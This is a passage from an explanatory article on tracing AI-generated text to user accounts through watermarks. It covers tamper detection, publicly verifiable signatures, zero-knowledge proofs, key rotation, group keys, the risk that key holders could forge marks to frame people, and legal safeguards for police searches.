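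An "intact" result is good evidence that the wording is the model's own. A "tampered" result is harder to interpret, because correcting a spelling mistake or quoting only the second half of a text also breaks the fragile mark. The method is also less sensitive to changes near the end of a text, because a change there disturbs few later tokens.

Bileve, an earlier scheme, uses a digital signature to detect changes to a text. When Feng and colleagues tested it, verification failed on 91.1% of texts that nobody had changed. The signature covers the model's tokens, and software that reads the finished text may divide the same words into different tokens.

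*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the watermark depend on what the text means. It trains a neural network to produce two watermark patterns that agree on harmless text but differ on malicious text. While the model writes, the sampler uses the standard pattern for harmless content and the other for malicious content. If a malicious text has the malicious-content pattern, the model probably wrote the malicious content itself. If the pattern is missing, someone probably changed the text afterwards.

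DualGuard's detector scored a maliciously altered text higher than a harmless one about 93% of the time. The green-list method did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, DualGuard caught only 26–78% of altered texts. It was also less accurate at telling whether malicious content came from the model or a later edit, ranking those pairs correctly 87% of the time.

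The tests included only altered texts that a classifier had rated malicious. Such a classifier would probably not rate the manager's confession malicious, so DualGuard might miss it. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) takes a related approach, using a mark that responds to changes in meaning and sentiment. According to Li, Ren and colleagues, that method makes altered text look unmarked. This would protect the manager from a false match but hide that someone had tampered with the letter.

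None of these experiments used marks that identify accounts. If the provider still has the original answer, comparing it with the letter would settle the matter more reliably than any of these methods.

### Which part of the text carries the mark?

A text can match an account even if the incriminating sentence came from somewhere else. Suppose someone adds a 20-token threat to a 380-token letter from a chatbot. The letter as a whole may match the account clearly, but the threat is too short to test by itself. Even if the model had written the threat, its 20 tokens would score only about 1.3 on average in the green-list example, and about one in 11 unmarked sentences scores that high.

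*Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) addresses edited texts in which only some parts may still carry the mark. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) covers documents containing text marked with several keys, which may belong to different users. Such methods can show that one account generated most of a report and another generated a long passage in the middle. They are much less useful for a single sentence, and no watermark can show who inserted one word.

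### Did the model compose the text?

Even an unedited, correctly traced text may contain someone else's ideas. Anthropic warns that people use Claude to proofread, translate, summarise and convert texts, so a mark indicates that Claude may have processed the content but doesn't prove that Claude was the original author.

If a journalist has a chatbot translate an extremist leaflet for an article and someone else republishes the translation, the republished text carries the mark of the journalist's account. The mark does not record the prompt, which contains the original leaflet and would show that the journalist had asked for a translation.

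Images raise the same problem. *TRACEMARK* identifies the user who requested an edit, but not the sequence of users who edited the picture. The detector could therefore identify someone who only brightened a defamatory image.

### Whose key is it, and who was using it?

The provider's mapping from keys to accounts has to be correct for the time when the text was generated. If a provider changes keys or reuses account numbers, today's mapping may point to the wrong customer for an old text. Dated records of every assignment would prevent this mistake.

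With business customers, the key may identify a company instead of a person. Suppose an airline runs a customer-service chatbot under one key, and thousands of travellers use it. If one of them gets it to write an abusive message, the mark identifies the airline. Only the airline's session records could lead to the traveller, and if the chatbot doesn't require a login, those records may contain little more than an internet address.

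A personal account does not always identify its user. Families and colleagues share passwords, criminals steal them, and a developer may accidentally publish the API key that gives software access to an account. In each case, the watermark is the same as if the account holder had typed the request. The provider needs login records to tell these cases apart.

The person who generated a text also may not be the one who misused it. A security trainer might ask a chatbot for a sample scam email and put it in a public course, where a scammer copies it. Tracing the watermark would correctly identify the trainer as the person who generated the email, even though the trainer scammed nobody.

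### From a scam email to an account

This invented example uses the earlier green-list figures. A retired man receives a 400-token email that appears to come from his bank. It tells him to move his savings to a "safe" account and gives its number. The police send the email to an AI provider that has a million customers, each with a separate key.

One account scores 6.2, above the threshold of 5.61. The next highest score is 4.9, about what the best of a million unrelated keys would reach by chance. A chance match is unlikely, because an unmarked email would score 6.2 or more under at least one key only about once in 3,500 times. Forgery is harder to rule out because the email is too short to test for it reliably. If the police find seven more emails from the same sender, the combined 3,200 tokens would be enough for tests like those of Gloaguen and colleagues.

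The account belongs to a freelance translator. She may be the scammer, but she may also have translated the email for a client or had her password stolen. Someone may even have taken a genuine bank letter that she translated and changed the account number. The watermark looks the same in all four cases, so the police need other records:

| Record | Would support the accusation | Would point elsewhere |
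|---|---|---|
| Request log | She asked for an email posing as the bank and received this text | She asked for a translation, or the original answer had a different bank account number |
| Login history | The request came from her usual laptop and location | It came from a new device in another country, just after a password reset |
| Payment data | She paid for the account with her own card | Somebody opened the account in her name with a stolen card |
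| Account and key records | The account had this key before the man received the email | The provider assigned the key to her account only afterwards |

The request log is the most useful of these because it can test several steps at once. If it contains the same email, generated before the man received it, a chance match or a forgery becomes very unlikely, and the prompt shows what the user asked for. If the log is complete and doesn't contain the email, the match is almost certainly wrong. But if the provider has deleted its logs, the absence of a record isn't evidence against the match, which becomes much harder to check.

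Payment data is weaker evidence because it shows who paid for the account, not who typed the request. The bank account number in the email may be more useful, since the police can use it to find out who received the money without relying on the watermark.

Suppose the log shows that the translator pasted in a Polish text and asked for an English version two days before the man received the email, and that the login came from her usual laptop. The detector has found the right account, and she made the request, but the scam may be her client's. To find the client, the police need her emails and invoices, which the AI provider doesn't have.

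## How can a monitor be given access without the power to follow or frame people?

In the scam-email example, the provider ran the test for the police, so they never held the translator's key. In most schemes the sampler and the detector share one secret, as Milis and colleagues describe, so anyone who can test for an account's mark can also write it. If the police had been given the key, a dishonest officer could have used it to steer an open model's word choices and produce a second scam email that matched the translator's account as clearly as her own texts do. Giving investigators only the suspect's key keeps them from tracing other customers, but they could still use it to frame the suspect.

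Publishing the key would make this worse. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* points out that anyone could then flood the internet with marked text that no model wrote, so a match would no longer be evidence that a model wrote the text.

A hosted detector keeps the key with the provider, but the provider then sees every text that a monitor checks, and the monitor has to trust the answer. The same paper gives the example of a company in court for generating an offensive text. It would be odd to ask that company whether the text carries its mark. As a partial remedy, the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to provide, on request, a digitally signed result that contains a hash of the text (a short fingerprint computed from it), the time and the detector's identifier. The signed result does not prove that the answer was true, but the provider cannot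 later deny having given it, and two people who get different answers about the same text can show this by comparing their results.

Several designs try to do better:

| Design | Can the monitor write the mark? | What stays hidden from the monitor | What stays hidden from the provider | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the key | Yes | Customer names, without the mapping | The texts checked | Available in open-source software |
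| Hosted detector | No | The key | Nothing | In use |
| Public signature | Only by reusing a genuine signature | The signing key | The texts checked | Prototype for text |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | The key | Nothing | Prototype for text |
| Private query | Not directly, but detailed scores help | The key | The texts checked | No deployed service |
| Split custody | Only if one body holds whole keys | Names, the key or both | Depends on who runs the test | No deployed service |

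### Signatures that anyone can check

With a digital signature, the owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that cannot be used to sign. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* describes a way to hide such a signature in the wording of a text.

The model first writes a short opening passage as usual. The software hashes and signs this passage, which produces 328 bits, or 360 with some error correction. It then writes these bits into the text that follows, one or two for every block of 16 or 32 characters. For each block, the model proposes text until the software finds that its hash gives the right bits. This takes two tries on average for one bit and four for two bits. Anyone can check the text by recomputing the hashes, reading off the bits and testing the signature against the opening passage. The check took about 0.01 seconds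 in the prototype, and the provider never learns that someone ran it.

The signature needs more than 1,000 tokens of text even in its most compact version. It is also fragile, because each block's hash depends on the blocks before it, so changing one early word scrambles nearly all the later bits. The proof guarantees detection only if a passage twice as long as the signed unit, or at least 2,000 tokens, survives word for word. By comparison, a green-list mark can identify one account among a million in 350 tokens and can survive dozens of edits in a longer text.

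The signature gives limited protection against framing because it covers only the opening passage, which is 16 or 32 characters long in the tested settings. Since anyone can compute the block hashes, a forger could copy a genuine opening and have another model write completely different blocks that produce the same signature bits. The paper's proof doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that an accepted text shares a stretch as long as the signed opening with a genuine output. A provider can sign a longer passage, which forces a forger to copy more genuine text.

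Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, explain that the usual guarantee against false positives assumes the writer has never seen marked outputs or the detector's answers. That assumption fits an honest human writer, but not someone trying to frame an account holder. Lin et al. therefore require that any accepted text closely resemble an output the model really produced, even if the forger has collected many outputs and can use the detector.

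The design divides a text into blocks, and each block carries a signature of the one before it. The software signs a hash that shows whether two blocks are similar, so a block still passes if a few characters are replaced but not if its content is new. No later block carries a signature of the last one, so the guarantee covers every block except the last.

The detector can also recover the original wording. If someone had replaced a word in the manager's letter from the previous section, a checker could see what the model wrote. But the construction handles only replacements, so it would not work in that example, where the colleague deleted the word "not" and shifted everything after it. Recovery also reduces privacy, because if the key is public, anyone could read wording that a user had deliberately edited out.

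Lin and colleagues prove that a version of the watermark with a secret detection key can tolerate changes to a fixed share of the text. In the version that anyone can check, the tolerable share shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. Both results are proofs, and they give no text lengths for a working system.

*DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is more robust because it gives up exact recovery. The provider signs a 32-bit payload and lists it in a registry. Each token counts as a weak vote for or against one of many yes-or-no equations derived from the payload. A checker adds up the votes and compares them with the registered payloads, so changing a few words affects only a few votes. The prototype accepted at least 96.7% of marked texts under each of eight kinds of editing and reuse. It also rejected all the unmarked texts, but with 30 prompts per setting, zero errors are still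 compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

However, Fu and colleagues concede that if anyone can compute the votes, anyone may be able to write text that imitates a payload already in the registry. If each payload stood for an account, such text would be enough to frame the account's holder. The registry would not prevent this, because it only stops people from inventing new payloads.

An older idea, used in *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), is to train one neural network to write the mark and another to detect it, so that the provider can publish only the detector. Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025), in *PVMark*, object that when the mark depends on few preceding tokens, an attacker can use the published detector to train a copy of the network that writes the mark. Milis and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that no cryptographic scheme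 was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once, so they proposed publishing one of two ordinary keys.

### Why images have the same problem

The simplest scheme in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) hides a signature in the lowest bit of each colour value in an image, so no value changes by more than one step in 255. Nobody without the signing key can forge the signature, but ordinary compression would destroy it.

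Their second design signs a description of the picture instead of its exact pixels, so that the signature can still be checked after compression. A neural network condenses the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that should stay nearly the same after cropping or compression. The provider signs the embedding and hides the embedding and signature in the picture with an ordinary robust watermark. A checker extracts them, verifies the signature, and compares the signed embedding with a new one computed from the picture in its current form.

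They prove that this works if the embedding model cannot be fooled, but every current model they tested could be fooled. One of the best gave matching pictures a higher similarity score than unrelated ones 98.6% of the time. That fell to 5.7% after an attack that changed each colour value by at most four steps in 255. A forger could use such changes to make a defamatory picture match somebody else's signed embedding. A public detector has to include the embedding model, so attackers can study it for as long as they like. Attackers quickly broke a similar image-matching model that Apple had put on users' devices in 2021.

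The limited space in a watermark is a smaller obstacle. Common signatures at full security need at least 384 bits, but the publicly available watermark that Fairoze and colleagues cite carries at most about 200. They suggest storing the signature and embedding in an online database and hiding only a reference to them in the picture. Checks would then fail whenever the database was offline, and its operator could see which pictures people were looking up.

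### Public checking does not prevent tracking

A newspaper can use a public signature to check a leaked document without telling the provider. But if the signature identified an account, anyone could follow that account. Cohen and colleagues show that their account-level scheme becomes publicly detectable when built on the signature watermark described above. Anyone could then read the code in a text and link it to other texts with the same code, even without knowing the customer's name.

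For now, the amount of text required would limit this. The method needs about 110 blocks to cover a 28-bit account number. If each block must hold a signature of more than 1,000 tokens, tracing one account takes over 110,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. A shorter public signature would remove that obstacle, so public checking is much safer for a mark that all of a provider's customers share.

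Even with a public detector, people still have to trust the provider to mark every customer's text. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) notes that the provider could sell unmarked "ghostwriting" access to selected customers. The detector can't show whose text the provider chose not to mark.

### Proving that the detector ran correctly

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Duan and colleagues apply this to ordinary secret-key watermarks, including green lists and SynthID-Text. The provider first publishes a commitment to its key, a value that hides the key and that no other key matches. In a dispute, the provider runs its detector on the text and issues a proof that the committed key gives the reported number of green tokens. The other side checks the proof and calculates the z-score from that number.

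The provider has to commit to its key before a dispute begins. About one random key in 100,000 gives an unmarked text of 200 tokens a score of 4.2, so a provider that could choose its key afterwards could try keys until one matched. It could also deny a genuine match by presenting a key it had never used.

Setting up and producing the proof for 2,000 tokens took about 30 seconds with green lists and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text. A proof for a 24-bit message in 1,920 tokens took about 75 seconds, with the message's six parts processed in parallel. Checking each proof took less than two seconds. The provider has to generate its text with a hash function that suits such proofs. Common hash functions such as SHA-256 don't, so a provider whose watermark already uses one would have to replace it before adding proofs.

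The proof hides the key from the monitor, but it doesn't hide the text from anyone. It also reveals the exact green count, so someone who could demand proofs for many edited versions of a text would get the detailed feedback that makes forgery much easier.

With account-level keys, a provider needs only one proof to show that a text matches an account, but it would need a million proofs to show that the text matches none of a million accounts. At about 16 seconds per proof for a 200-token text, this would take one server roughly six months if the provider can't reuse any work between proofs. Embedding an account number in the watermark avoids this, because one proof covers the whole decoding.

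A proof cannot show where the marked text came from. The provider holds the key, so it could write a text in a customer's name, run the detector honestly and prove that the text matches. Public signatures have the same problem, since the provider also holds the signing key.

### Checking a text without showing it

The EU Code suggests that users submit a version of the content that hides its meaning, but this is hard to do with text. A green-list detector needs pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a monitor could at best split the text into these pairs and shuffle them. But the pairs overlap, so the provider could put most of the text back together. SynthID-Text needs runs of five tokens, which are even easier to reassemble.

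An oblivious pseudorandom function, a cryptographic protocol, is a better tool. The monitor disguises each run of tokens, the provider applies its key to the disguised value, and the monitor removes the disguise to get the pseudorandom number it needs. This hides the text from the provider and the key from the monitor. A 400-token text takes 400 exchanges per key, or 400 million if a million accounts each have their own key, so the method suits a shared key or a single suspect much better than a search across all accounts.

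The monitor would then have a score for every token, which is the most dangerous feedback to give a forger. To return only "yes" or "no", the two sides would also have to add up the scores in disguised form, which would take extra work. None of the detectors that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer works this way.

Private queries, like a locally run detector, would hide searches by an authority as well as those by a newspaper. To keep its queries private but open to audit, a monitor could log a hash of each text before checking it. The log would not reveal the text, but an auditor could later demand the text and confirm that it matches the hash. This works only if the service refuses to run queries that aren't in the log.

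### Dividing the keys and the names

Another approach is to divide the information so that no single monitor holds all of it. An independent detection office could hold the account keys, labelled only with random numbers, while a court registry held the list matching numbers to customers. The office might find that a threatening letter matches number 48213, then ask the registry for the name and give its reasons. The registry would see the request but not the letter.

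Splitting the mapping from the keys limits tracking by hiding customers' names from the office, but the office can still link texts to each other, including signed ones. It can also plant evidence to frame number 48213, because it holds that account's key.

To prevent planted evidence as well, two bodies could each hold half of every key. For a 128-bit key, one body would receive 128 random bits and the other would receive the bits that combine with them to give the key. Neither half alone reveals anything about the key. The two bodies would need to run the detector jointly without combining the halves, because whoever combined them could keep a copy of the key. This method, called multiparty computation, is far slower than an ordinary test, and a 350-token search among a million accounts involves 350 million pseudorandom values. Checking one named suspect, or decoding an account number under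 a shared key, would be much more manageable.

Multiparty computation is an established technique, but no AI provider has announced that it splits watermark keys or mappings this way. Splitting them also would not restrain the provider, because its sampler needs the whole key to write the mark. Someone who distrusts the provider gains little from any of these designs unless the provider stops marking individual accounts.

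### Sharing a key among many accounts

Aremu and colleagues propose three limits a provider can build into a deployment: shared or group keys, key rotation, and restricted access to detectors and mappings. They say they have tested none of these, so what follows is inferred from their other results and the earlier green-list figures.

Group keys are a compromise between one key for all accounts and one for each account. Suppose a provider sorts a million accounts into 1,000 groups of 1,000 and gives each group a key. A match then narrows the source to 1,000 possible accounts. Tracing a text to a group takes about 200 tokens, compared with 350 for a single account. A text planted to frame someone would also implicate a group instead of one person.

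The provider can still finish an investigation by searching its logs for the text, checking 1,000 accounts instead of a million, but someone with only the keys and the mapping can't finish it this way. Other clues may still narrow the group down. If an anonymous blog is about a small town and only one of the 1,000 customers lives there, the group key gives the blogger little protection.

Groups should also keep the same members, because reshuffling them every week would help anyone who has the mapping to identify individual accounts. Two random groups of 1,000 out of a million share about one account by chance. If an observer with the mapping found two posts from the same blog, written in different weeks, only the blogger and about one other person would be in both groups. A third post from another week would usually identify the blogger.

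### Changing keys every week

In rotation, the provider replaces an account's key at regular intervals. Suppose a marketing agency publishes 80 AI-generated texts a week under its own name, and an employee uses the same account to write an anonymous post. An outsider collects the agency's texts for 50 weeks and tries to recognise the account's watermark in the post.

| | One permanent key | A new key every week |
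|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts per key after 50 weeks | 4,000 | 80 |
| Outsider's accuracy among 16 accounts in the nearest test | 73.0%, with 4,000 texts | 11.3%, with 100 texts |
| Agency's keys in the provider's mapping | 1 | 50 |
| Tokens needed to trace the post among a million accounts, with the mapping | 350 | 435 |

With weekly keys, only the 80 texts from the week of the anonymous post share the post's pattern. The other 3,920 carry unrelated patterns, so collecting texts for longer does not help.

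Someone with the keys and the mapping can still trace the post to the agency. They test it against every weekly key, find that it matches the key for week 31, and use the mapping to see that this key and the other 49 belong to the agency. A million accounts now have 50 million keys, so the threshold rises from 5.61 to about 6.25 and the average text needs 85 more tokens. If they know in which week the staff member generated the post, they don't need the extra tokens. Aremu and colleagues therefore say that rotation limits linking only for observers who cannot see which old and new keys belong together.

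Key rotation protects businesses with public chatbots less well. An outsider could ask a shop's chatbot 600 questions a day and collect more than 4,000 labelled answers in a week. The provider would have to change the shop's key daily or even hourly, or let many shops share one.

### Deleting keys and controlling the mapping

Rotation can limit insiders too if the provider destroys the old keys, or at least the record of who had them. But deleting keys doesn't help if the provider computes them from a master secret, an account number and the week, because it can compute them again. It would have to use a new random secret each week and erase the old one.

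With Fu and Russell's two marks per text, a provider could delete keys on schedule and also follow the EU Code's rule on older content. It would permanently keep the key for the common mark, so people could still check whether its model was involved, and delete only the keys for the account marks.

With embedded messages, a provider can go further and put a new random reference number in every answer. Only a separate mapping from numbers to accounts would show which account a number belonged to. A monitor with the decoder would find a different number in each of a blogger's posts and could not link the posts. This protection would depend on the mapping, which the provider could keep on a separate system, release one entry at a time and erase after a fixed period.

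Such numbers have to be longer than account numbers. A service that writes a billion answers a day would need 39 bits to number a year's output, but only 28 bits to number 180 million accounts. Recent methods already recover 36-bit messages from most unedited 200-token texts, so the extra length is not prohibitive. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement as a defence against tracking. It works only if all accounts share the same keys, because separate keys would link each account's texts whatever numbers they carried.

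### Rules for each query

Technical limits restrict what a monitor can do alone, but rules have to govern what the provider, or several bodies acting together, may do on its behalf. Besides the rules on authorisation, purpose and objections mentioned earlier, Aremu and colleagues ask for rules on whether authorities may keep key mappings or accumulate results from different investigations. They also want providers to assess explicitly how far their watermarks make customers linkable, separately from whether the watermarks comply with the law.

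Suppose the police want to trace a threatening letter. A system with firm limits might require them to ask a judge for permission to trace that one letter and to state the offence they are investigating. The provider would run the search and return one account or none. It would keep the keys, so the police would need new permission to trace another text. If they asked to trace a leaflet, the judge could ask why, given that the case is about a letter.

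A body independent of both the police and the provider logs each search, recording who asked, under which permission, when, and with what result. It stores a hash of the letter instead of its text, because a log of texts and names would be a record of people's anonymous writing. An auditor can use the log to find misuse that no single permission would reveal. For example, if judges approved 12 searches in a year and the detector ran 40,000, somebody was screening texts in bulk.

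Deletion dates apply to the results as well as the keys. Otherwise the police could build a private list of matches and follow people through old cases without running another search. The account holder receives notice and can appeal, though a judge may approve a delay in the notice if necessary. To challenge the match, she needs the letter, the score, the threshold and the version of the key, so the provider has to keep these until the time for appeal ends. An independent expert can then repeat the test, and the account holder can argue that someone stole her password or altered a sentence.

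None of these rules can be enforced if the police have their own copy of the keys, because no judge would then review their searches and no log would record them.

### Would such limits protect criminals?

Investigators have a serious case against strict limits. A romance scammer may use 50 accounts on several dating sites, and finding the whole network requires testing many messages and linking the matches. Requiring separate permission for each message would slow this down while victims kept sending money. Notifying the account holder could warn the scammer, and when someone threatens violence, there may be no time to get a judge's approval.

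The case for limiting a monitor's access rests on the concern Aremu and colleagues raise about repeated attribution. Without limits, a monitor given access for one fraud case could use it to follow people into unrelated parts of their lives.

Rules can meet most of the investigators' objections without giving them the keys. A judge can authorise a search of all the messages in one fraud case, and an emergency procedure can allow an immediate search with review the next day. Once the provider has traced one scam message, it can also act on its own by closing the account and using its login and payment records to look for related ones. These arrangements take time and staff, but they don't make an offender untraceable.

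Deletion and group keys have a more serious drawback, because they can also prevent legitimate tracing. If a provider erases account keys after 12 months and a victim discovers a fraud after 14, the watermark can no longer identify the account. Keeping the keys longer would help that victim, but it would also extend the period in which someone who steals or misuses them can trace every customer's past writing. Group keys avoid this trade-off only while the provider still has logs to search within the group. The right retention period therefore depends on how late victims usually report such crimes, which a provider could estimate from its own abuse reports before choosing one.
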